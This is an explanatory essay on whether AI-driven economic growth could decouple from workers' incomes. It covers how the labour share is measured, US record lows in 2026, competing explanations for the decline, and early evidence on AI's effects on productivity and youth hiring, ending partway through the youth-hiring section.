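# Does AI-driven growth decouple from human economic interests?

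## What would it mean for growth to decouple from people?

Economic growth is a sustained rise in the goods and services an economy produces. For most of the industrial era, it also raised workers' pay, because producing more required workers and employers had to compete for them. Artificial intelligence (AI) could weaken that link if software and machines come to do most of the work people are now paid to do. Output could then keep growing while wages or household incomes fall behind, or while a smaller share of it serves human purposes. The word "decoupling" is commonly used for all of these outcomes, but some are much milder than others, and evidence for one is often not evidence for another.

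### How output becomes income

The standard measure of output is gross domestic product (GDP), the market value of what a country produces in a period minus the value of the goods and services used up in production. A loaf of bread counts at its full price, so the flour in it is not counted again. St. Louis Fed's *GDP* (2013), a primer from a branch of the US central bank, stresses that GDP measures market activity, not well-being.

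Spending on this output becomes somebody's income or covers a cost of production, so statisticians can also measure GDP from the income side. BEA's *Glossary* (2016), the list of definitions behind the US national accounts, gives four components: compensation of employees, taxes on production (less subsidies), depreciation, and an operating surplus that consists roughly of profits, interest and rents. Compensation includes wages, salaries and employers' contributions to pensions and insurance.

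The labour share is the fraction of an economy's income that workers receive as wages, salaries and benefits. Capital income is what owners receive as profits, interest, rents and payments for the use of machines and software. Labour and capital income do not add up to gross income, because part of it covers depreciation and production taxes. DiSalvo and York, in *Capital Is Not Taking Half of America's Income*, estimate that capital receives only 17 to 24 per cent of gross income in the United States.

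The labour share is hard to measure partly because of the self-employed. A plumber who owns a van earns both pay and a return on capital, and nobody records the split. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics assumes that the self-employed earn the same per hour as employees, according to its paper *Estimating the US labor share*. In 17 quarters between 1981 and 1987, this assumption implied that their capital income was negative. Statisticians must also choose whether to subtract depreciation from output before calculating the labour share. Subtracting it is more suitable for measuring workers' share of what is available to consume, while leaving it in is more suitable for comparing pay with productivity.

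Productivity here means output per hour of work, and a real wage is a wage adjusted for prices. A gap between the two can come from a change in the labour share or from the price indexes, since statisticians deflate output by the prices of everything businesses produce and pay by the prices of what consumers buy. The Bureau of Labor Statistics estimates that the mismatch between indexes explained nearly all of the American gap from the early 1970s to the turn of the century. Over the next 15 years, productivity growth exceeded growth in real hourly pay by 1.1 percentage points, of which the falling labour share explained 0.6.

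### What sets the price of work

In economists' usual account, workers earn what the last worker hired adds to the firm's revenue, which is called labour's marginal product. Suppose bakers cost $200 a day. If a tenth baker would add $260 a day to a bakery's revenue after ingredients, the owner gains by hiring one. If an eleventh would add $220, the owner hires again, and stops when the next baker would add only $200. Since the bakers are interchangeable, they all earn that amount. Competition also keeps firms from paying less, because if a firm pays less than an extra worker would bring in, a rival can profit by offering more.

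The same reasoning applies to ovens, land and computers. In *The Distribution of Wealth*, Clark (1908) called it a "natural law" that would, without friction, give every contributor to production the wealth it creates. How much one more baker adds depends on how many bakers there already are and on what the ovens can do without a baker, so a person's pay can change even when their skill and effort stay the same.

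Employers often have some power to set wages, and they can then pay workers less than the marginal product, which is what the last unit of labour adds to output. *Monopsony in the US Labor Market* (Yeh, Macaluso and Hershbein, 2022) estimates that workers in American manufacturing earn 65 cents of each marginal dollar they generate. *The State of Labor Market Competition* (U.S. Treasury, 2022) puts the loss across the whole labour market at roughly 20 per cent of the competitive wage. Researchers dispute how much of the measured gap comes from employer power. If power were the cause, a binding minimum wage should close the gap. *Monopsony, Markdowns, and Minimum Wages* (Faia, Lochner and Schoefer, 2026) tests this using the minimum wage that Germany introduced in 2015, and finds that the measured gaps moved at most a quarter as far as the theory predicts. Pay therefore only tends to match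 the marginal product, but an employer with wage-setting power has no more reason than a competitive one to pay above it. Once machines can do the same job, that upper limit matters most.

### The pay identity

Total pay is the labour share multiplied by output. This is true by definition, whatever one believes about AI:

total pay = labour share × output

If an economy has an output of 100 and a labour share of 55 per cent, workers receive 55. If output then rises to 120 while the labour share falls to 50 per cent, workers receive 60. Their income rises despite their smaller share because output grew by proportionally more than the share shrank. For total pay to fall, the share would have to drop by more than a sixth, to below about 45.8 per cent.

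| | Output | Labour share | Total pay | All other income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 55% | 55 | 45 |
| Relative decoupling | 120 | 50% | 60 | 60 |
| Absolute decoupling | 120 | 45% | 54 | 66 |
| Near-total automation | 1,000 | 1% | 10 | 990 |

Relative decoupling means that pay or household income rises more slowly than output. Absolute decoupling means that it falls while output rises. When the labour share falls, total pay lags behind output, but pay may be either rising or falling.

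Total pay in the identity can rise while individual workers earn less. If total pay rose from 55 to 60 while the number of workers grew by 10 per cent, the average worker would be slightly worse off. The typical worker can also fall behind the average one. The economists Pessoa and van Reenen found that between 1972 and 2010 American productivity rose by 84 per cent and the median wage by 8 per cent. They call this 76-point difference "gross decoupling". They then compared productivity with average compensation, including benefits, and deflated both by the same price index. The remaining gap, "net decoupling", was about 13 per cent in the United States and practically zero in Britain, where the gross figure had been 42 points. Most of the gross gap came from widening inequality among workers, the rising cost of benefits and, in America, the choice of price index, and little came from income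 moving from labour to capital.

### Four claims under one word

People who say that AI will decouple growth from human interests may have any of these in mind:

- Pay lags output.
- Pay falls while output rises.
- Household income from all sources, including capital income and government payments, lags output or falls.
- Production no longer needs people, or no longer serves what they want.

Pay can lag far behind growth without falling. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) models an economy with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all economically valuable work given enough computing capacity. In the model, labour's share of income approaches zero, but total wages stay at or above their pre-AGI level as long as computing capacity and human skill are the only scarce resources. Under other assumptions pay can fall, for instance if investors buy robots instead of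 equipment for workers to use.

Falling pay, in turn, need not mean falling household income. In the last row of the table, workers' pay has dropped from 55 to 10 while output has grown tenfold. If every household owns an equal stake in the machines, each has ten times its old income, ignoring taxes and depreciation, even though the labour share is 1 per cent. If one household in a hundred owns all the machines instead, output, pay and the labour share are the same, but nearly everyone is much poorer. Forecasting living standards from wages therefore also requires assumptions about ownership, taxes and transfers. Where the owners live matters too, since GDP includes what a country's factories and data centres earn for owners abroad.

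Household incomes can also lag while production depends on people as much as ever. If foreigners own a country's mines, its GDP may rise while its residents' incomes stay flat, even though the mines need local miners and the metal goes into goods for consumers elsewhere. People could also be financially comfortable when production no longer needs them. Restrepo observes that if half of us stopped working today the economy would collapse, whereas in the AGI economy "we would not be missed". He mentions a universal income funded by the earnings of machines as one remedy. This would replace the lost income but not the sense that one's work matters to others.

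The most extreme claim is that production would no longer serve human wants. GDP would be a poor indicator of this because it adds together household consumption, investment, government purchases and net exports. Growth made up entirely of chips and power plants would count the same as growth made up of food and housing. This is ordinarily harmless because firms invest in order to sell something to people later. But if machines kept producing mainly to make more machines, GDP could grow very fast with little benefit to anyone.

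### Compute and the AI innovation loop

Compute is the computing capacity that trains and runs AI systems. Economic models treat it as an input to production alongside labour, but its supply can grow with output. Firms can turn part of this year's output into next year's chips and data centres, whereas a new worker takes about two decades to raise and educate, and higher output does not produce more workers. Trammell and Korinek (2023) build their review of the field, *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, on this difference between labour and capital such as compute.

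For now the asymmetry favours labour. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input replaces another, and the estimates that Trammell and Korinek rely on put it at one or less for capital and labour. At that level machines are worth little without people to work with them, so the scarcity of people limits output and keeps wages up. This changes if machines become close substitutes for workers. In the extreme case, machines can replace workers one for one. If workers then contribute 55 to output and compute contributes 45, one doubling of compute cuts the labour share from 55 to 38 per cent, and five doublings cut it to under 4 per cent, while workers' total pay stays at 55.

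Compute has been growing at about that speed. Trammell and Korinek cite estimates that the capacity of the world's stock of Nvidia chips doubled about every ten months over six years. At that rate, five doublings take a little over four years. They calculate that if AI software were as capable and efficient as a human brain, the stock of early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers. This result depends mostly on the assumption about software, and growth in chips alone does not make them good substitutes for people.

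Research also turns growth in compute into a cycle, the AI innovation loop. AI raises output, and part of the proceeds buys more compute, if somebody is willing to finance it. Some of that compute does research, which yields better AI and better technology generally, and these raise output again. Economists disagree about how fast the loop could run. In Restrepo's model, using compute for science makes output grow faster than compute, but growth stays exponential unless the supply of compute explodes. Trammell and Korinek describe conditions under which the feedback is strong enough for the growth rate to keep rising. Much depends on how quickly new ideas become harder to find.

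### Why a stable labour share came to seem normal

For much of the twentieth century, economists had little reason to worry about decoupling. John Maynard Keynes wrote in 1939 that the stability of labour's share of income was among the "most surprising, yet best-established, facts" in economic statistics. It was surprising because economists since David Ricardo had expected the share to change with the quantity and quality of other inputs, and the quantity of machinery had grown enormously. In 1961 Nicholas Kaldor included steady shares of wages and profits in a list of regularities that any theory of growth should explain. *Growth and the Kaldor Facts* (Herrendorf, Rogerson and Valentinyi, 2019) reports that economists still treat consistency with the list as the minimum requirement for a credible growth model.

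The textbook model meets the requirement by construction. It uses a production function of the form

Y = A K^θ L^(1−θ)

where Y is output, A technology, K capital, L labour and θ a fixed number between zero and one. If firms pay each input its marginal product, labour receives the fraction 1 − θ of output however much capital there is. With θ at one third, workers get two thirds for ever. Put a constant share into the pay identity and total pay grows exactly as fast as output, so an economist who starts from this model has ruled out decoupling before looking at any data.

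Trammell and Korinek give an economic reason why the share might hold steady. Capital accumulates as the economy grows while labour stays scarce, so inventors profit most from technology that makes each worker more productive. Such technology lets the effective supply of labour keep pace with the supply of capital. But this mechanism works only while people are the bottleneck, and sufficiently capable AI would remove that bottleneck.

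The historical evidence for a constant labour share is also thinner than textbooks suggest. Herrendorf and colleagues point out that Kaldor's paper presented no data and only summarised patterns in other people's work. They found that in the post-war period the American labour share had no trend before 1990 and declined afterwards. The British share fell in the 1970s and 1980s and then rose back to about two thirds. Kraemer (2010) found such large long-run swings in income shares that he called the assumption of constancy invalid or at least highly questionable. If he is right, a decline lasting a few decades is less unusual than the textbook model implies, and a falling share alone would not show that AI has decoupled growth from people.

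## Is labour's share of income falling?

Labour's share of income is falling in the United States, and in 2026 it reached its lowest level on record. The evidence for other rich countries is weaker, and economists disagree about whether labour's share has fallen there at all once the accounts are made comparable. Most of the American decline came before generative AI, so older causes must explain much of it.

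### The American record

The most widely quoted series comes from the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) and covers businesses outside farming. Phillips (2026), in *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*, reports that labour's share peaked at 66.2 per cent at the end of 1960 and was 53.7 per cent in the first quarter of 2026. The decline was uneven. The share was still 63.9 per cent in early 2000, as Crosby noted in *A new low for American workers* (2026), and since 2010 it has mostly stayed between 54 and 57 per cent. Most of the decline since 2000, around seven points, therefore came before anyone was using a chatbot at work.

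The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) announced another record low for the second quarter of 2026 in *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*. In November it put the third quarter at 53.0 per cent and called that the lowest figure in the series, so it must by then have revised the second quarter's figure upwards. Its revised estimate for the third quarter, published in December in *Productivity and Costs* (2026), is 52.7 per cent, the lowest since the series began in 1947. Differences of a few tenths of a point mean little, though, because revisions can be as large. Hiring Lab, the research arm of the jobs site Indeed, reported a first estimate of 54.1 per cent for the first quarter, which the BLS later cut to 53.7.

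A second measure divides employees' compensation by gross domestic income, which is GDP measured from the income side. This share was 49.6 per cent in the third quarter of 2026. According to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026), it was on track for its first full year below 50 per cent since records began in 1929.

Employee compensation rose, but profits rose faster. The St. Louis Fed's *National Income* (2026), which uses Bureau of Economic Analysis data, shows employers paying $16.35 trillion at an annual rate in the second quarter, 4.8 per cent more than a year earlier before adjusting for inflation. The Bureau of Economic Analysis's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) reports that profits, including those American companies earn abroad, increased by $384 billion in the second quarter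 and $206 billion in the third. EconoTimes' *Corporate Earnings Rise to 13.37% of U.S. GDP* (2026) puts corporate earnings at $4.42 trillion in the third quarter, up 23 per cent in a year when GDP rose 6 per cent before adjusting for inflation. Those growth rates imply that the profit share rose to 13.37 per cent from about 11.5 per cent a year earlier.

### Why the measures disagree

The two labour measures cover different parts of the economy. The BLS measure excludes farms, government, nonprofit institutions and households, leaving about 76 per cent of GDP. Gross domestic income covers the whole economy, including the rent that statisticians assume homeowners pay themselves. That rent involves almost no labour, so when it grows faster than other income, the compensation share falls even if nothing has changed in any workplace. Government has the opposite effect, because statisticians value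 its output largely at the cost of its staff.

The treatment of the self-employed matters more than it may seem. Suppose an economy has an output of 100. Employees receive 50, the self-employed take home 10 from their businesses, and the remaining 40 consists of company profits, depreciation and other items. The self-employed work 16 hours for every 100 that employees work. The labour share depends on how much of their 10 counts as pay:

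| Assumption about the self-employed | Their labour income | Labour share |
|---|---|---|
| Count none of their income as pay | 0 | 50% |
| Divide it as the rest of the economy divides its income | 5.6 | 55.6% |
| Assume the same hourly pay as employees | 8 | 58% |
| Count all of it as pay | 10 | 60% |

The compensation measure uses the first assumption and the BLS uses the third. The choice affects trends as well as levels. Suppose half of the self-employed take jobs, do the same work for total pay of 4 and still earn 1 from renting out their tools. Labour's share rises from 50 to 54 per cent under the first assumption, although nobody's work or income has changed, and stays at 58 per cent under the third. Comparing compensation's share of income with its 1929 level is therefore not very informative, because far more Americans then worked for themselves, many of them on farms, and their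 earnings did not count as compensation.

Elsby, Hobijn and Şahin (2013), in *The Decline of the U.S. Labor Share*, recalculated the BLS series under other assumptions and concluded that about a third of the published decline came from the way the bureau estimates self-employed pay. This does not explain the other two thirds, and their data end well before the recent lows.

Owners of incorporated businesses also make labour's share hard to measure. A dentist who owns a practice can take $300,000 as salary, or half as salary and half as profit, and since 1986 American tax law has often rewarded the second choice. In *The Rise of Pass-Throughs and the Decline of the Labor Share* (2022), Smith, Yagan, Zidar and Zwick used tax records to estimate that such shifts account for about a third of the fall in the corporate labour share between 1978 and 2017. This income still goes to people who work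 for it, but they are usually well off, so counting it as labour income does little for the typical employee.

Labour's measured share depends on how statisticians treat software. Suppose a firm sells goods for 110, pays wages of 60 and spends 10 on software. If statisticians treat the software as a running cost, like electricity, the firm's value added is 100 and labour's share is 60 per cent. If they treat it as an investment, like a machine, value added is 110 and the share is 54.5 per cent. The United States switched to the second method for software in 1999 and for research and development in 2013, and applied both changes to past data. Koh, Santaeulàlia-Llopis and Zheng (2020), in *Labor Share Decline and Intellectual Property Products Capital*, reversed the changes and found that the long-run decline in labour's share disappeared.

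Their result suggests that much of the decline reflects a shift towards intangible assets. The decline also depends on assigning all the income from those assets to capital, although some of it goes to programmers and founders whom firms pay in shares. I would not conclude that the decline is an illusion, since software lasts for years and somebody owns the income from it.

Such assets also wear out quickly, and both headline measures count depreciation as part of income. The Federal Reserve's *Distribution of National Income* (2026) puts compensation at $15.75 trillion in the third quarter of 2025 and national income, which excludes depreciation, at $25.61 trillion. Compensation was about 61.5 per cent of national income but only about half of GDP. As the economy uses more short-lived capital, the gross share can fall without owners having any more to spend. Bridgman (2018), in *Is Labor's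 Loss Capital's Gain?*, found that the American net labour share had fallen much less than the gross share and was still within its historical range when his data ended.

These corrections overlap, so it would be wrong to add them together to cancel the decline, but they do make its size uncertain. The recent direction is less uncertain, because the tax rules and accounting conventions behind the corrections did not change between 2025 and 2026 in a way that would produce new lows in both headline series.

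### Is the fall global?

Labour's share of income has fallen slightly worldwide. The International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for work, estimated in its May 2025 *World Employment and Social Outlook* update that labour received 52.4 per cent of global income in 2024, down from 53.0 per cent in 2014. It calculated that workers would have earned about $1 trillion more in 2024 if the share had not fallen. The global figure resembles the American one only by coincidence, since the ILO covers whole economies and the BLS covers only businesses. It is also less certain than it looks, because in many poor countries most people work for themselves, and the ILO has to estimate their pay from that of employees with similar characteristics.

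The idea of a long global decline comes mainly from *The Global Decline of the Labor Share* (2014). Karabarbounis and Neiman tried to avoid the self-employment problem by looking only at corporations, which in principle pay everyone who works for them. In their data, the global corporate labour share fell by about five percentage points from the early 1980s. It fell in 42 of the 59 countries with enough years of data to measure a trend, and those 42 included the United States, Japan, China and Germany.

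In *Revisiting the Global Decline of the (Non-Housing) Labor Share*, Gutiérrez and Piton (2020) challenged the claim that labour's share has fallen globally. American statisticians exclude nearly all self-employed people and most housing from the corporate sector. Many other countries include a good deal of both, which lowers their measured labour share, and rising rents then lower it further. After adjusting for these differences, Gutiérrez and Piton found that labour's share was fairly stable in every major advanced economy except the United States.

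The measured trend also depends on the starting date. In several European countries wages grew much faster than productivity in the 1970s, so a series that begins around 1980 starts near a peak. *Labor Shares in Some Advanced Economies* (Cette, Koehl and Philippon, 2019) corrected for the starting date, housing and self-employment, and found no general decline. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, left out housing, farming, mining and the public sector in its 2018 work on wages and productivity. It found that the labour share had fallen since the mid-1990s in about half of the member countries it examined.

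For the large rich economies, I find Gutiérrez and Piton more convincing. The comparability problem they identified is real and biases the results towards the decline that Karabarbounis and Neiman found. However, their correction does not cover most developing countries, and the OECD's mixed results show that the United States is not the only member with a falling share. Still, anyone who attributes the decline to a cause that should operate everywhere, such as cheap computers, now has to explain why labour's share fell so much more in the United States than in other countries with the same computers.

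### Cheaper machines and automation

Karabarbounis and Neiman attributed the decline partly to cheaper machines. The price of investment goods relative to consumer goods fell by about a quarter over the period they studied, mainly because of computers. Labour's share tended to fall more in countries where this price had fallen more, and from that pattern they estimated an elasticity of substitution between capital and labour of about 1.25. When the elasticity is above one, a fall in the price of machines leads firms to buy so many more that total spending on machines rises relative to wages. On that estimate, cheaper capital explains roughly half of the global decline.

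Most other studies put the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour below one. In that case, the same fall in machine prices raises labour's share, because firms buy only a few more machines and spend less on them overall. Oberfield and Raval (2021), in *Micro Data and Macro Technology*, used the choices of individual American factories to estimate an elasticity between 0.5 and 0.7 for manufacturing. The cross-country estimate also has the measurement problems that Gutiérrez and Piton found in the labour shares.

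Automation can lower labour's share even if the elasticity is low. A task model treats production as a list of tasks that people or machines perform. When a machine takes over welding, the income from welding goes to the machine's owner. New tasks for people raise labour's share. *Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) uses industry data to estimate both effects for the United States. Between 1947 and 1987, the loss of tasks reduced the demand for labour by 0.48 per cent a year, and new tasks increased it by 0.47 per cent. From 1987 to 2017, the loss was 0.70 per cent a year and the gain only 0.35 per cent.

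This fits the American timing quite well. But Acemoglu and Restrepo inferred tasks, rather than observing them directly, from changes in industries' labour shares that prices and investment could not explain. An industry where employers kept more of the revenue without automating would therefore look as if it had automated.

In *Is Automation Labor-Displacing?*, Autor and Salomons (2018) measured an industry's technical progress by the productivity gains that the same industry made across many rich countries, and followed the effects through its suppliers and customers. Industries with faster progress shed jobs and paid a smaller share of their income to labour. Growth elsewhere made up for the lost jobs but not for the lost share. In their estimates, technical progress accounts for a substantial part of the decline in labour's share over three decades, but not for its acceleration in the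 2000s, which stands out most in the BLS series.

### Dominant firms

Autor, Dorn, Katz, Patterson and Van Reenen studied changes within industries in *The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms* (2020), using American census records from 1982 to 2012. A very productive firm with high profit margins usually spends a small part of its revenue on wages, even if it pays each worker well. If such a firm takes customers from its rivals, the industry's labour share falls even when each firm's own labour share stays the same. Autor and colleagues found that this shift in sales accounted for most of the decline, and that the labour share fell furthest in industries where sales had become most concentrated. The average share of sales going to an industry's four largest firms rose from about 15 to 30 per cent in retailing and from 38 to 43 per cent in manufacturing.

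Kehrig and Vincent (2021) confirmed part of this for factories in *The Micro-Level Anatomy of the Labor Share Decline*. Labour's share in American manufacturing fell from 62 per cent in 1967 to 41 per cent in 2012, while at the typical factory it rose by three percentage points. This is hard to explain by any force that reduced labour's share everywhere at once. But most low-share factories did not stay that way. Their labour shares fell as they grew and recovered within five to eight years, so the factories that held down the average kept changing.

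If firms are growing more dominant, they should also earn profits beyond the normal return on capital. In *Declining Labor and Capital Shares*, Barkai (2020) estimated what American firms would have had to pay investors for the use of their capital between 1984 and 2014. That cost fell as a share of output because interest rates fell. Labour's share fell too, and the share going to pure profit rose. If he is right, cheaper machines cannot be the main reason labour's share fell, because capital's share also fell. Karabarbounis and Neiman replied in *Accounting for Factorless Income* (2018) that the same calculation implies very high pure profits in the 1960s and 1970s, which few people believe. They added that some of what Barkai counts as pure profit may be a return on capital that statisticians fail to measure.

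This evidence does not show why a few firms pulled ahead. They may have used technology better, or governments may have let them buy up or exclude their competitors. The superstar account also does not fit other rich countries well. Autor and colleagues found similar shifts towards large firms there, but the harmonised labour shares stayed roughly flat.

### Trade, bargaining power and housing

Elsby and colleagues thought trade was the most promising explanation for the fall in labour's share. If an American company moves the labour-intensive part of production to China and keeps design and marketing at home, what remains in the United States uses less labour per dollar of output. The American industries that faced the largest increases in import competition had the largest falls in payroll's share of income. If that relationship held across the whole economy, it would account for 3.3 of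 the 3.9 percentage points that the payroll share lost over 25 years.

Extrapolating like that is risky, because an industry comparison cannot measure effects that trade had on every industry at once. Simple trade theory also predicts that labour's share will rise in the countries that receive the labour-intensive work, yet Karabarbounis and Neiman found a fall in China. Import competition from China rose fastest in the 2000s, which fits the timing of the main American decline but not the latest one.

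Weaker bargaining power would lower labour's share even without changes in technology or trade. Stansbury and Summers (2020), in *The Declining Worker Power Hypothesis*, added up the extra pay that American workers get from belonging to a union or working in a large firm or high-paying industry, compared with similar workers elsewhere. This extra pay fell from about 12 per cent of nonfinancial companies' net output in the early 1980s to about 6 per cent in the 2010s, enough in principle to explain the whole decline in those companies' labour share.

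The decline in worker power does not predict when or where labour's share fell. American unions lost members quickly in the 1980s, but the BLS measure of labour's share held up until about 2000. Elsby and colleagues found little sign that the share had fallen more in industries where unions had shrunk more. The unionised share of Britain's workforce fell by more than half after 1979, yet labour's share of income there recovered to about two thirds. Worker power may still have mattered, for instance by determining who kept the savings when production moved abroad.

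Housing is a different kind of explanation because it does not involve employers. Rognlie (2015), in *Deciphering the Fall and Rise in the Net Capital Share*, examined capital's share of income after depreciation in the large rich economies since 1948. The share fell until the 1970s, then rose by more than it had fallen. Housing accounted for all of the overall increase, while in the rest of the economy the fall and the rise cancelled out.

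Higher rents are a serious problem for tenants' living standards. But they explain little of the recent American decline in labour's share, because the BLS series excludes owner-occupied housing and has still fallen to a record low. Rognlie's long-run comparison also starts when capital's share was high, whereas someone who began working in 1975 has seen only the rise in that share.

### Too many explanations

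Grossman and Oberfield (2022) reviewed this literature in *The Elusive Explanation for the Declining Labor Share* and found that the effects attributed to different causes add up to far more than the decline itself. Part of the reason is that the causes are connected. In *Not a Typical Firm* (2021), Hubmer and Restrepo modelled an economy in which automation has a fixed cost, so large firms adopt it first. These firms then gain customers and their labour shares fall, while the typical firm's labour share rises. Researchers could attribute this outcome to dominant firms or to automation, depending on which they studied, without misreading their data.

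The lows of 2026 are too recent for any of these studies to cover, but early official data allow a rough calculation. Labour's share equals the labour cost of a unit of output divided by its price. In its first estimates for the second quarter, the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that businesses' labour cost per unit had risen 1.4 per cent in a year and the price of their output 4.7 per cent. This implies that the share was about 3 per cent, or somewhat under two percentage points, lower than a year before. About a third of that fall came from prices rising faster than hourly pay, which went up 3.6 per cent. The rest came from a 2.1 per cent rise in output per hour, which reduced the labour needed for each unit.

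Productivity grew faster at nonfinancial companies, where output per hour in the third quarter was 5.0 per cent higher than a year earlier, according to revised Bureau of Labor Statistics figures. Labour cost per unit was 0.8 per cent lower, and profit per unit was 18.7 per cent higher. One would expect this pattern if new technology were raising output and owners were collecting most of the gain, but profits often jump when productivity does, and wages sometimes catch up later.

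## How much of the gap between growth and pay is due to AI so far?

AI probably accounts for only a small part of the gap between growth and pay in the United States, most of which predates generative AI. The best evidence of harm is that employers have been hiring fewer people in their early twenties into the occupations where AI is most useful, and even there AI may not be the only cause. Many commentators suspect that AI has a larger role. Axios' *The AI boom belongs to capital, not workers* describes weak pay growth during the AI boom as part of a trend that began in the 1980s and that AI looks likely to make worse.

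AI could widen the gap in several ways. Firms could spend so much on data centres that GDP grows without much extra pay. AI could raise output per worker while owners keep the gain, or it could reduce employment or wages.

### Building the data centres

American companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on equipment for AI, but much of it is imported, and buying it adds nothing to American GDP. Imports are subtracted when GDP is calculated, so a firm that pays $100 million for imported servers raises investment and imports by the same amount and leaves GDP unchanged. If it also pays local builders $30 million for a data center to house them, GDP rises by up to $30 million, and a good part of that is wages.

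The correction for imports is now large. Roytburg (2026) reports in *‘I don’t think there’s a floor’* that net imports of large computers, the category that includes AI servers, rose from roughly $50 billion a year through 2023 to an annual pace of $450 billion in the summer of 2026. The increase equals about 1.2 per cent of GDP, so counting the investment without subtracting the imports would overstate AI's contribution to American output by that much. The domestic part of the boom still matters to some industries. One manager in Chicago told the Federal Reserve that their industry would be in recession without data centres.

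The investment boom therefore does little to explain the fall in labour's share so far. An imported server generates hardly any American income for workers or owners when it arrives, while construction generates both wages and profits. Some workers may lose indirectly because AI projects compete with other borrowers for funds. Roytburg points out that higher long-term interest rates discourage homebuilding.

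The effect on labour's share changes once the servers are running, because a data centre employs few people. *What Will Artificial Intelligence Mean for the Labor Market and the Economy?* (2026), by the Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr, notes that some firms now spread the cost of AI chips over five years or more instead of the traditional three. Over five years, $450 billion of servers would lose $90 billion of value a year. If the servers raised GDP by that amount and nobody's pay changed, employees' share of income would fall from 50 per cent to about 49.9 per cent. After five years of purchases at the same pace, it would be about 49.3 per cent. That fall would be noticeable, but all of the extra income would go towards replacing worn-out servers.

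### Productivity before and after AI

Gregory Daco, chief economist at EY-Parthenon, argued in September 2026 that the productivity gains behind the record-low labour share largely predate the AI boom. Roytburg reports that Daco attributes them to a decade of ordinary automation, capital spending and restrained hiring by firms that had overhired after the pandemic. In the second quarter of 2026, output grew 1.7 per cent while hours worked grew only 0.3 per cent. Pay rose 2.6 per cent, which Daco estimates was flat or slightly negative after inflation. Output per hour therefore rose while real pay did not, but these figures would be the same whether AI or something else had raised productivity.

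Barr gave a similar explanation in February. Productivity growth had been high for five years, since before ChatGPT existed. During the pandemic and the labour shortage that followed, firms invested in labour-saving technology, and people started an unusually large number of new businesses. In December 2025, only 17 per cent of American businesses told the Census Bureau that they used AI, although about 30 per cent of those with more than 250 employees did.

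This argument from timing is good but not conclusive, because AI may have replaced the earlier causes as they faded. Barr himself observes that the gains from past innovations wear off, so the economy might need AI just to keep productivity growing at its usual rate. AI could then account for much of the growth in 2026 without any visible acceleration.

Company executives credit AI with a larger effect than Daco does. *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 734 financial executives near the end of 2025 about how AI had changed revenue and employment at their firms. Their answers implied that AI had raised revenue per employee by about 0.6 per cent in 2025. Their expectations for 2026 implied a gain of 1.6 per cent at small firms and 2.4 per cent at firms with 500 or more workers.

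The expectations for 2026 are hard to reconcile with the official figures. Output per hour in American businesses rose by 2.1 per cent in the year to the second quarter of 2026. If AI contributed about two points of that, the causes that were raising productivity before AI contributed almost nothing. The figure for 2025 is easier to believe, but it still depends on executives' guesses about what would have happened without AI.

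Revenue is also an imperfect measure of output. A firm that uses AI to write better advertisements may simply take customers from a rival, which raises its revenue per employee without increasing what the economy produces. Some of the gains that Baslandze and colleagues found may be of this kind, since they were most strongly associated with better products and reaching customers more effectively. But when Baslandze and colleagues asked executives directly about output per worker, the executives reported larger gains than the revenue figures implied. The researchers suggest that improvements take time to turn into revenue.

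Experiments on individual tasks show much bigger effects. *Will Artificial Intelligence Broadly Raise Living Standards* (Barr, 2026) describes one in which AI cut the time professionals needed for short reports and analyses by 40 per cent and improved the quality of their work by 18 per cent. Such gains are smaller when averaged over a whole economy. If the same time saving applied to tasks that take up 5 per cent of all working hours, it would free 2 per cent of all working hours, and productivity would rise only if firms used that time to produce more or paid for fewer hours. New technology can also lower productivity at first, while firms reorganise around it.

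Barr cites a forecast, scaled up from the task evidence, that over the next decade AI will add 0.3 to 0.9 percentage points a year to growth in total factor productivity, meaning output from given amounts of labour and capital. The upper end would match the effect of internet technology in the late 1990s. Other forecasts are much lower or higher.

### Hiring of young workers

The clearest sign of AI in the labour market comes from payroll records. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), first published in August 2025, uses data from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for other firms. The latest version follows a fixed set of firms with between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees from January 2021 to June 2026. It ranks occupations by how easily language models could automate their tasks, divides them into fifths, and tracks employment in each fifth by age.

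They found no widespread loss of jobs. Total employment at these firms rose by about 6 per cent between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026. In the most exposed fifth of occupations it rose by about 4 per cent.

But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment since 2022 has fallen by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grown by about 10 per cent in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations is therefore 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the rest, a gap that was 15 per cent in July 2025. Experienced workers in the same occupations show no comparable gap.

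Employers caused this shortfall by hiring less, not by dismissing more people. Since 2022, young people in the most exposed occupations have become less likely to leave their jobs, and their rate of leaving has fallen at least as much as that of young people in the least exposed occupations. A graduate applying for a first accounting job would have found fewer openings, while a 40-year-old accountant would have noticed little change.

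Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used records showing whether people hand tasks over to the AI model Claude or get help with them. Young people's employment fell in occupations where users mostly hand tasks over. Where AI mostly helps people, there was no similar decline, and employment among workers over 40 grew slightly faster. This may be because language models are good at textbook knowledge, which is most of what a new graduate offers, and weaker at what people learn through years of practice.

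### Interest rates, overhiring and education

Besides AI, two changes in 2022 could each have reduced the hiring of young office workers. The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March, eight months before ChatGPT appeared, and technology firms that had hired heavily during the pandemic started to cut back. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore repeated their comparison, adjusting for characteristics of each occupation. The table gives the change in employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed fifth of occupations relative to the least exposed fifth, from November 2022 to June 2026, at firms with records going back to 2018.

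| Adjusted for | Relative change (percentage points) | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −18 | ±7 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −18 | ±8 |
| Remote work | −15 | ±9 |
| Share of graduates | −9 | ±10 |
| All three | −8 | ±11 |

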